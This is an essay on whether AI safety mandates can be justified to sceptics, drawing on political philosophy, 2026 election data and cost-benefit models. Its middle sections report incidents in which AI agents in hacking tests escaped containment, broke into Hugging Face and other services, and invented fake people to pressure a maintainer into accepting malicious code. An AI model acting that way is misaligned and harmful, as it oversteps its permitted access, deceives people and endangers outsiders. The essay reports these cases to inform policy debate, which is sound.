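Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a factual claim counts as a public reason. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* defends a demanding one, which requires the relevant scientific experts to agree on the claim. High estimates of extinction risk fail this test, since the tournament's AI experts disagreed widely with one another. The claim that AI agents sometimes break into systems they were never told to attack would probably pass, because this has happened.

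Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, suggests excluding only claims that deny established science. This test would exclude young-Earth creationism but not a minority theory of evolution held by biologists. Most people on both sides of the AI dispute would pass it, so it leaves their dispute to ordinary politics.

An accessibility test falls between the two. A reason passes if other citizens can assess it by standards of evidence they share, even if they end up rejecting it. This test seems to fit AI best, because it lets legislators act before the experts agree but stops them from relying on evidence that nobody else can examine. For example, Congress couldn't justify a law with the inside information that an Anthropic employee mentioned to Patel unless somebody published it. Transparency laws can therefore make later mandates easier to justify, by letting sceptics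 check evidence that a company had kept private.

### A laboratory head who thinks her virus is harmless

Suppose a scientist runs a laboratory that studies a bat virus. A biosafety rule requires high containment for any virus that grows in human cells, until animal tests show it is safe. Her virus grows in human cells, and containment would cost the laboratory $300,000 a year. She knows more about the virus than the inspectors do and is convinced it can't make anyone ill.

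By Narayanan and Kapoor's wording, the scientist seems to have a valid objection. The rule limits her freedom because of a belief that her virus may be dangerous, and she reasonably rejects that belief. But exempting every scientist who is sincerely convinced that their virus is safe would also exempt the overconfident ones, whose laboratories need containment most.

The state can still justify the rule to her by standards she shares. She agrees that epidemics are terrible, that growth in human cells is some evidence of danger, and that scientists are sometimes wrong about their own viruses. She would want the rule to apply to a rival laboratory across the city. She thinks the rule is wrong in her case, but a general rule can be acceptable without being right every time. The animal tests also give her a way to prove her point and escape the burden.

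Her complaint would be stronger if officials had required containment because three respected virologists felt that viruses of this type were 5% likely to cause a pandemic but couldn't explain where the number came from. She couldn't check their reasoning, and no experimental result would exempt her from the rule. Her complaint would be stronger still if the animal tests had come back clean and the rule had stayed in force.

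AI rules differ in the same way. A test of whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon, like growth in human cells, is imperfect, but developers can repeat it and a safe model can pass. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would be harder to justify to a sceptic if it applied regardless of the test results. Legislators could reduce that problem by shortening the wait for developers that meet conditions set in advance, so that a sceptical developer would still have to wait but could act to shorten the delay.

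### What a fair vote can settle

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks it asks too much of politics to look for reasons everyone could accept. He argues that people disagree about justice itself but still need common policies, and that majority voting lets them choose one while giving each person's view equal weight. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that the losers of a fair vote should obey the result, because ignoring it would treat their own judgement as worth more than everybody else's. He limits this to decisions that leave the losers as equals, so a majority may not take away the sceptics' right to vote or speak.

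Rawls also thought a majority's law can bind citizens who don't consider it the most reasonable one, but only if officials and citizens have followed public reason. On the democratic view, the state doesn't need the laboratory head's agreement, but it owes her a fair procedure that includes the chance to argue her case, an equal vote and the chance to get the rule repealed. California's SB 53 is easier to defend by this standard than the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic. Legislators debated and voted on SB 53, while the defense secretary gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term, although the penalty for refusing rested on a statute that Congress had passed.

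Majorities can treat small groups carelessly. The direct costs of a frontier law fall mostly on a handful of developers and hardly at all on millions of voters. Some philosophers in Gaus's tradition would require supermajorities for this reason. But a supermajority rule favors people who are content with no law, and it is hard to see why they deserve that advantage unless the presumption of liberty is correct.

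American sceptics already have much of this protection. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a Senate majority of at least 56 to 44 in November. If the majority stays at 56, a federal AI law will need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it, and the president can veto it.

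Cremer and Kemp want democratic control over judgements about extreme risk in particular. Few people study human extinction, those who do have similar backgrounds, and deciding which risks to take depends on values as well as facts. Cremer and Kemp would put proposed policies before deliberative assemblies and then seek approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform group of individually better problem solvers. That result supports their case only if the citizens know enough to contribute, which is one reason to have them deliberate before they vote.

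Cremer and Kemp also worry about how frightened governments act. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the basis for mass surveillance. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Their worry applies to the Frontier Act, which would give one official an emergency power over AI development.

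Democratic control wouldn't necessarily mean lighter rules. Citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and many experts complain that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Sceptics who ask for a vote on AI may get a stricter law than officials would have written.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough. In a separate Pew survey, 56% of AI experts said the same.

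Newer figures from the November 2026 midterm elections are less directly about regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice.

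That question combines two subjects. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes opposition to data centers, and NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. A voter whose electricity bill had gone up could call data centers a major factor without having any opinion about loss of control. Someone can also call AI a major factor when asked about it directly and still care more about prices. Days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

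These majorities are large enough to show that AI safety rules in general would have public support. They don't show that the risks are real, or that voters would support a particular bill once they knew its drawbacks. Gallup's question mentioned slower development, but respondents may have imagined anything from a few weeks of testing to a ban lasting years. On Waldron's view, a poll also doesn't bind anyone. A legislature still has to debate a specific rule and vote on it, and the sceptics get to make their case before the vote.

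### Who caused the backlash?

The practical version of premise 3 is that coercing sceptics provokes resistance. Amodei blames this resistance partly on people who are more worried than he is. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, sounding like preachers or science fiction writers and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks it was clear even then that this would provoke a backlash and polarize the issue. By 2025, enthusiasm about AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions.

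Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls this account false in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He attributes the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also blames the passage of time, because people took their survival so far as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. He concedes some overreach, saying that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake and that several proposals set their computing thresholds too low. But he points out that Anthropic used the argument for surgical rules against SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considers already remarkably surgical.

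Amodei's essay supports Mowshowitz in places. Amodei writes that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, so it is hard for even the simplest measures to overcome its "political economy". He says that American policymakers have largely rejected both chip export controls and judicious regulation, neither of which he considers extreme. He adds that the least responsible companies argue hardest against regulation.

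The two explanations lead to different predictions. If overreach is the main cause, modest rules should meet only mild opposition, and the public should lose sympathy as demands become bolder. If economic interests are the main cause, even modest rules should meet well-funded opposition, whatever the public thinks.

New York provides the best test so far. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary in June 2026. The bill Bores first got through the legislature was stricter than the final law, but neither version came close to a pause or a ban. The reaction looks far more like what Mowshowitz would predict. Public First, a pro-regulation group that Amodei and Anthropic help to fund, spent $15 million supporting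 Bores, so his defeat doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending decided the result.

Public opinion also doesn't fit the overreach theory well. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in September, Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence. In November, two-thirds of voters still expected AI to do more harm than good. This is weaker evidence than the Bores race, since many voters may never have heard of either proposal and most had other reasons to dislike AI, including a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks that year.

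NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won their races, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The industry did badly in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve such races called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

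White's totals include cryptocurrency money, and Democrats were winning almost everywhere, so we can't conclude that voters punished politicians for opposing AI safety. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions that favored Democrats so strongly that they won even in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Many of the Republicans the industry supported would probably have lost anyway.

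The timing of the spending is more informative than the results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI groups changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. By Sledge's figures, as reported by HR NEWS, the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The attack on Bores had also mobilized safety advocates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of his employees objected. Overreach did cause a backlash in 2026, as Amodei's theory predicts, but in this case the industry had overreached.

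Overreach by safety advocates could still backfire. A ban that shut down popular products might turn voters against safety rules in a way that a reporting duty never would, though nobody has tested this yet. But if wealthy opponents fight modest rules about as hard as strong ones, legislators avoid less conflict by proposing modest rules, and premise 6 becomes a weaker reason for restraint.

The threat of backlash is also a poor measure of whether the state has wronged anyone, because it depends on how much money and influence the sceptics have. A small laboratory that can't afford a lobbyist has the same moral complaint about a pointless rule as a company that can spend millions on elections, though only the company is likely to make legislators regret the rule.

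## Risks imposed on people who never agreed to them

Sceptics who must obey a safety law can complain that somebody else's judgement governs what they do. Without the law, their neighbours may have a similar complaint. If a laboratory head doubted that her bat virus was dangerous and no rule made her contain it, the people living nearby would bear the risk that she was wrong, without having agreed to it.

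A serious objection to Amodei's asymmetry between mandates and voluntary measures is that, if frontier AI endangers outsiders, the absence of a mandate lets developers decide how much danger everyone else is in. Outsiders can't decline that risk or withdraw from it later. Amodei counts what a mandate would add to a world without one, mainly lost value and the coercion of people who doubt the risk. This makes the absence of a rule look like a neutral baseline, in which nobody imposes anything on anyone.

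The state limits how potential victims may defend themselves against risks from private companies, so it bears some responsibility for the risks they still face. Hugging Face, for example, could not lawfully have stopped the attack itself by breaking into OpenAI's systems. This weakens the objection that the state imposes mandates but only fails to prevent private risks.

### Two tests that reached outsiders

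OpenAI had weakened its models' usual refusals for the test that led to July's break-in at Hugging Face, because it wanted to find the upper limit of their hacking ability. OpenAI says the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

The intruders reached some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models its users download, but it had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know who had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, and OpenAI later found that the models had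 also used accounts on four other services. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second company the models hacked.

The other case involved a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

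AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. The maintainer had no part in either decision.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide, and looking for troubling combinations. OpenAI decided to run its test and stood to benefit from the results, while Hugging Face was mainly exposed. AISI's case is less troubling because AISI doesn't sell models and its tests are meant to protect the public, including people who maintain software. But the maintainer hadn't agreed to be exposed. Anyone who runs a public project expects some attacks without consenting to them, just as people in a crowded city expect some pickpockets without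 consenting to be robbed.

Other tests also went wrong. Anthropic reports four incidents in which an evaluation partner mistakenly connected Claude to the internet after Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Meta disclosed a similar error. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failures differed but that in each case "they weren't being monitored".

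### Mill and the harm principle

The philosophical case for the objection usually starts with the harm principle from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), under which society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The principle mostly protects freedom, because it bars society from forcing people to do something merely for their own good.

In *Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says people should also be free to act on their opinions, provided they do so at their "own risk and peril", a condition he calls indispensable. A developer who thinks loss of control is a fantasy is entitled to say so and to risk its own money on being right, but Mill's argument doesn't entitle it to risk a stranger's computer.

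He was clear that a definite risk of damage, like actual damage, can justify interference. But he didn't say how likely or serious the damage must be for the risk to count as definite. Two people who accept his principle could therefore disagree about whether a 3% chance of catastrophe is a definite risk.

The principle also makes harm to others necessary, but not sufficient, to justify interference. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, yet society shouldn't step in to help them. So even when a developer clearly endangers others, the state may be right to leave it alone if interfering would do more harm than good.

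Mill's treatment of poisons is closer to current AI law. He opposed rules that would make it hard to buy a poison for an innocent purpose, but he accepted a rule requiring sellers to label it as dangerous, since a buyer would hardly want to be unaware of the danger. A transparency law, like the label, gives customers a warning they can act on, but it does less for outsiders such as the maintainer, who couldn't have avoided the agent by reading a safety report about Claude.

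### Forbidding a risk or paying for it

Robert Nozick wanted a state that did little more than protect people's rights and enforce their contracts, but even he thought it could forbid some risky acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks how likely an act must be to harm someone before it violates their rights.

If imposing any chance of harm on people violates their rights, then driving through a town violates the rights of everyone who lives there. Nozick saw that allowing risks below a cut-off, such as one chance in a million, fits badly with a theory of rights in which stealing even a penny is a violation. Such a theory doesn't excuse small harms, so it has no principled way to excuse small probabilities. Requiring everyone's consent instead would let any resident veto all the traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk concludes that none of the standard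 moral theories, in their usual forms, has a satisfactory answer.

Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. One drawback is that people may fear an injury even when they are sure of being compensated for it. A simpler problem with catastrophes is that a company can't compensate the dead, and few could pay for the harm an epidemic causes.

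Compensation is uncertain even when the victim survives and knows who is responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release records of what its agents did and commit $100 million worth of computing power, so that the platform's users could build better defences. This was a request, not a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

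Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky act for their own safety may owe compensation to the person they stop. Suppose a town bars a man with epilepsy from driving. He might never have caused an accident, and he now has to pay for taxis, so the people made safer by the ban should help him pay. Nozick limited this to ordinary activities that matter in people's lives, so the town would owe nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette with strangers.

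This suggests a different response to Amodei's worry that the sceptics may be right. If a rule might burden a harmless company for everyone else's benefit, the public could keep the rule and pay part of the company's costs. A frontier developer would have a weak claim to compensation, because training the world's most capable models is hardly an ordinary activity, but a small business that lost access to a tool it relied on would have a stronger one. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger project fails at every step, but one can accept Nozick's point about compensation without accepting his theory of the state.

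### When may one person endanger another?

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. He tries to preserve this right without banning activities such as driving, and looks for a rule to determine when it can be overridden.

He first considers allowing a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh it. Under this rule, a factory could make its neighbours ill as long as the rest of the country gained enough. A rule that each exposed person must gain more than she risks would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop strangers from driving in a town where their trips don't benefit every resident they put at risk.

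Reciprocity avoids this problem. A driver accepts the risk from other people's driving, they accept the risk from hers, and all of them are better off than if nobody drove. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while using products from a factory that pollutes somebody else's air.

Hansson adds a requirement of fairness, because a system could benefit everyone and still leave one group with nearly all the danger and little of the gain. His final rule permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Whoever imposes a risk must therefore justify it to each person exposed, and showing that the total benefits outweigh the total risks isn't enough.

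Frontier AI partly meets this standard. Hugging Face's whole business depends on AI, and people who never use a chatbot may still benefit from a drug that AI helped find. But there is little reciprocity, because a software maintainer can't expose OpenAI or the British government to comparable risks. Hansson calls his rule preliminary. "Equitable" needs a definition, and whether a system works to someone's advantage depends on the alternative. The maintainer may be better off with today's AI industry than with none, and better off still if that industry faced tighter rules.

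Driving shows that a society can't ban every risk people impose on one another, but societies still regulate driving. Drivers need licences and, in most places, insurance, and they have to obey speed limits even if they are sure they could safely go faster. The example is therefore a good argument against banning AI development just because it carries some risk, but a poor argument against mandates in general.

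*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes two senses of risk, how probable a harm is and how far it would depart from the normal course of events. It is unusual for a careful driver with sound brakes to hit someone, but unsurprising when a driver who never checks his brakes does, even if the probability on any one trip was tiny. In the second sense of risk, developers' position worsened over the summer of 2026. The first escape from a test might have been a freak event, but after several similar incidents it is harder to say that about the next one.

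### Who has to prove what

These theories leave open what to do when people disagree about whether a risk exists. That depends on the burden of proof, which determines who must supply evidence and who prevails if the evidence is inconclusive.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Stewart argues that developers should have to show that their project won't destroy the world, and says they instead demand definitive proof that it will before they change course.

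Stewart is right about the direction of Amodei's argument but exaggerates how much proof Amodei wants. The January essay uses the phrase "definitive proof" in reply to people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity, a claim that does need strong support. Amodei accepts voluntary measures and transparency laws on much weaker evidence, but for stronger mandates he puts the burden of proof on those who want them, and a developer may carry on while the evidence is inconclusive.

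Narayanan and Kapoor defend that allocation. In a footnote to their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people are using high estimates of extinction risk to justify restricting freedom. In their view, those people must defend their estimates, including against the charge that forecasters are biased towards high numbers. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to justify restrictions. They are also less demanding when the stakes are lower, as with policies to prepare for economic disruption.

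Both rules depend on their starting point. Stewart starts with outsiders who are safe until a developer endangers them, so the developer must justify the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor start with developers who are free until a government restricts them, so the government must justify the restriction. Each side is right that the other wants to impose something, and neither starting point is more natural than the other.

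According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the precautionary principle in international treaties and European law applies when there are scientific reasons to suspect a danger to health or the environment but the evidence isn't conclusive. Governments may then act, and often should. Developers can't defend themselves by saying that nobody has proved the danger. But the principle is less one-sided than its reputation, because developers don't have to prove safety and critics still need scientific grounds for their suspicion.

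That last condition matters because otherwise anyone could block an activity just by saying they feared it. A man may sincerely believe that his neighbour's Wi-Fi is making him ill, but she doesn't have to switch it off until he can point to some evidence. There is now evidence for the risk of AI agents attacking outsiders' computers. The evidence for the risk of human extinction is much weaker, and experts disagree about what it shows, so the complaint that developers are imposing that risk is more open to dispute.

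Some people inside the companies don't dispute the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei wants to protect people who doubt the risk, but that protection doesn't extend to a developer whose own leaders believe in it. Such a developer may have other defences, for example that a less careful rival would take its place.

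### Drugs and software

Governments already require the makers of some products, but not others, to show that they are safe before selling them. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress imposed this requirement on new drugs. Most software needs no such approval. A publisher can release a program with undiscovered faults, disclaim most liability in the licence and fix problems as users report them. Software that flies aircraft or runs certain medical devices is an exception, so the rule depends on what a product can do rather than on whether it is software.

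We require proof that a new drug is safe even though it mostly endangers the patients who take it, usually on a doctor's advice. We do so because patients can't judge a new drug for themselves and a mistake can kill them. Outsiders know even less about a frontier model than patients know about a drug, and they haven't agreed to the risk. On these grounds, the case for requiring proof of safety is stronger for frontier AI than for drugs.

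Software mistakes are usually easier to correct. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But a software update couldn't end an epidemic, and a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The drug rule also depends on having a test that can establish safety. A clinical trial can show that a drug is safe enough for a particular use, though never that it is perfectly safe. No test can yet show that a model is safe enough with respect to loss of control. AISI, whose job is to examine these models, did not anticipate how far the agents in its own exercise would go. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that a model is safe, a law that requires the demonstration is in effect a ban. Stewart might welcome that, but the law's supporters should then defend it as a ban.

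Even good tests miss some dangers. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers crashed cars with dummies of many sizes, including dummies of infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured many people, most of them slightly, and engineers made them safer by studying real accidents. Most technology improves this way, which works well as long as the early accidents are small.

The burden of proof covers both who must supply the evidence and who prevails when it is inconclusive. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so it makes sense to require them to supply it, whoever turns out to be right. Transparency laws already require some of this. Deciding who prevails is harder, and the answer can differ from one danger to another. The case for making the developer wait is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and would harm outsiders, and when a test could detect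 the danger. Biological weapons come closest to meeting all three conditions. The ordinary software rule seems adequate for faults that a company can repair cheaply.

### What the objection leaves open

If a risk to outsiders is credible, the state is choosing between imposing a mandate on developers and leaving outsiders exposed to a risk they never agreed to. Since neither group consented, the developers' lack of consent doesn't automatically favor them. That weakens the presumption against mandates, but it doesn't show that any particular mandate would work.

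The two incidents illustrate the difference. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face would not have needed approval under a rule like the one for drugs, which applies before sale, because OpenAI built it for internal research and never meant to release it. A compulsory wait between generations of models wouldn't have stopped either test. Mandatory pre-release testing could add to the danger, since it would mean more exercises like AISI's.

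Drug law suggests a more relevant approach because it also covers experiments. In the United States, a company needs government clearance before first testing a new drug on people, and participants normally have to consent. Developers couldn't get consent from everyone on the internet, but a law could require them to contain hacking tests and monitor them as they run. In a July letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee told OpenAI they were concerned that it seemed not to have detected its agents' attack in real time.

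Such a rule would still need evidence. AISI's security staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert that exposed the problem, which suggests faster detection would have helped. But the agent had been active for up to three days by then, and a more capable one might need only minutes.

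## How the chance that the sceptics are right enters the calculation

A safety rule that imposes little burden, such as a duty to monitor hacking tests, can be justified by a smaller chance of preventing harm than a long delay for the whole industry would need. A simple model makes this comparison exact and shows how the chance that the sceptics are right affects it.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, so that it will strike if nobody acts. L is the loss if it strikes, e is the share of that loss the rule averts, and C is the rule's cost. On average the rule saves p × e × L, so it is worth having when that exceeds C. Dividing both sides by eL gives the lowest p at which the rule breaks even:

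p = C / (eL)

Suppose a law costs $20 billion, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the law would avert 10% of that loss. (All figures in this running example are invented.) If the danger is real, the law saves $1 trillion, so the threshold for passing it is a 2% chance that the danger is real. If there is also a 50% chance that the law saves nothing, the average saving falls to $500 billion and the threshold rises to 4%. If legislators also count every dollar of cost three times, because the law imposes it on people who never agreed to it, the threshold becomes 12%.

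Regulators use a similar method, called breakeven analysis, when they can't estimate probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead even though nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall.

The method partly answers the complaint that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use. With a threshold of 4%, a legislator needs to know whether p is above or below 4%, but not whether it is 6% or 16%. Informed estimates of extinction risk fall on both sides of the threshold, and she can't avoid the judgement by calling the risk unknowable. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that policymakers have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and that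 every choice is an implicit bet. A legislator who accepts the other figures and votes the law down is betting that p is below 4%.

### Counting the sceptics once

The formula already includes the chance that the sceptics are right. If p is 5%, the sceptics who deny the danger have a 95% chance of being right, and the law still passes the test. A legislator who then demanded an extra margin of safety "because the sceptics may be right" would be counting the same doubt twice.

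Doubts about whether a rule would work belong in e, and fears of losing ground to China mostly belong in C. These doubts are also easy to count twice. If the original estimate that the law averts 10% of the loss already allowed for the chance of failure, halving it for misfires counts that chance again.

The chance that the sceptics are right also reduces the expected benefit of voluntary measures. Suppose five developers share the law's costs and benefits equally. One that adopts the measure by itself spends $4 billion and, if the danger is real, saves $100 billion on average. The measure is therefore worth its cost only if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 4%, which is also the threshold for the law. The company is free to spend its own money on the measure when p is only 1%, but it would still be spending $4 billion for an expected saving of $1 billion.

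Amodei's premise that the sceptics may be right justifies a higher bar for mandates only if a mistake does more harm, or matters more, when a law imposes it.

### What could raise the bar

One candidate is the extra moral weight on imposed costs. It avoids double counting, because someone who cares about consent would apply it even if everybody knew p exactly. But nobody knows how to derive the weight, so three is no easier to defend than two or ten.

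The weight should also apply only to people who object. If two of the five developers support the law, their $8 billion in costs counts once and the other three developers' $12 billion counts three times. The weighted cost is then $44 billion instead of $60 billion, and the threshold is 8.8%.

Giving extra weight to outsiders who never agreed to the danger is a larger adjustment. If unwilling developers' costs count three times, unwilling victims' losses should too. If all the developers object and all the losses would fall on outsiders, the law's costs and benefits both triple, and its threshold returns to 4%, as in an ordinary cost-benefit test. For a voluntary measure only the benefit triples, so its threshold drops to about 1.3%. Amodei's asymmetry remains, since the law still needs a probability three times as high as the voluntary measure does.

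Another possible reason to demand more of a law is that it copies one mistake across every company, but this doesn't change the average loss. Five companies that each have a 50% chance of wasting $4 billion will waste $10 billion on average, whether they go wrong together or separately. Copying matters when it leaves customers with no substitute, but that loss belongs in C, and a legislator who has included it there can't count it again. Copying also matters because the mistake may last longer when no company remains outside the rule to show that it is pointless.

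Leaving companies to decide for themselves also carries a risk of mistakes. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. The lowest estimate of p in the industry may then determine whether one is deployed.

The strongest reason to require more justification for a mandate than for a voluntary measure may be that laws are hard to repeal. Suppose the $20 billion cost is spread evenly over five years, and that after one year everyone will know whether the danger is real. If developers can drop the measure at that point, a false alarm costs them $4 billion. The expected cost is then $4 billion plus p, the probability that the danger is real, times the remaining $16 billion. The threshold above which the measure is worth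 its cost falls to a probability of about 0.8%. If a law has to run for all five years regardless, a false alarm costs $20 billion and the threshold stays at 4%.

This is the best way to rescue Amodei's argument. The sceptics are equally likely to be right in both cases, but if they are right, the loss is five times as large under the rigid law. The difference depends on how soon people learn the truth, and one year is an optimistic assumption because a year without a disaster would prove very little about loss of control. The ability to stop also has a drawback, since a company can drop a useful measure as easily as a useless one.

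### The value of waiting

If a law is hard to repeal, it may be better to delay passing it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the underlying idea in 1974, and Fisher restates it with a simple example in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner has to choose between developing a tract of wild land now, which is permanent, and deciding later. The planner is uncertain today about the future benefits of developing and of preserving the land, but will know them by then.

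Someone who forgets about learning will compare the average benefits and commit to whichever is higher. Leaving the land alone, however, keeps both possibilities open until the planner knows more. If D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the extra value of keeping the choice open is:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

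Quasi-option value, as the OECD and many economists call it, is the average result of choosing after learning the truth minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

If p is 5% in the running example, passing the rigid law now gains $5 billion on average ($25 billion in expected savings minus the $20 billion cost). Suppose legislators could instead wait a year and learn for certain whether the danger is real, but the delay would forfeit a fifth of the law's savings. They would avoid wasting $20 billion in 95% of cases and lose $100 billion in savings in the other 5%. On average, waiting would be $14 billion better than passing the law now, even though the law passes the cost-benefit test.

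The result depends heavily on how much they learn. If the year had only a one-in-four chance of settling the question, waiting would be slightly worse than acting at once. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. Evidence about AI often doesn't arrive that way, because developers may report incidents only when the law requires it. The value of waiting is therefore a reason to pass a transparency law early, even if it is also a reason to postpone an expensive restriction.

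Waiting can also hurt companies, because they have to plan without knowing what the law will be. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. A legislature that tries to protect investment by spending years considering an AI law may discourage some of that investment.

### When the harm is permanent

In Arrow and Fisher's example, developing the land was the permanent step, so the value of waiting favored preservation. Releasing a model that anyone can download is about as hard to undo as developing wilderness, so the same reasoning can support delaying the model's release instead of the law.

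Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a case with both kinds of irreversibility. A government can spend $2 billion to stop a source of pollution that does lasting damage. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year now. In ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal chances. An ordinary cost-benefit test favors acting now, with a gain of $500 million. But the government does a little better if it waits ten years and then acts only if the harm has risen to $30. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer:

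| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution disappears at 1% a year, not 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| Government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |

Damage that is more permanent favors acting early, and so does a policy that is easier to undo. The last row is the most interesting for sceptics because waiting is worth much more, even though the average harm is the same as before. Pindyck explains that only the good outcome affects the value of waiting, because waiting lets the government avoid the regret of having paid for a policy it turned out not to need. In the worse outcome, the government would adopt the policy anyway.

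That reasoning assumes the government can still act after the bad news. It suits dangers that build gradually, such as a rise in AI-assisted fraud, but not an engineered epidemic or an AI takeover, where the bad news might be the disaster itself.

The economist Sims argues that in environmental policy, the unrecoverable costs and the political difficulty of changing course often outweigh the permanence of the damage. If AI were similar, legislators should lean towards lighter rules. Whether it is similar depends on the danger, because most environmental damage leaves people alive to repair it, and an AI disaster might not.

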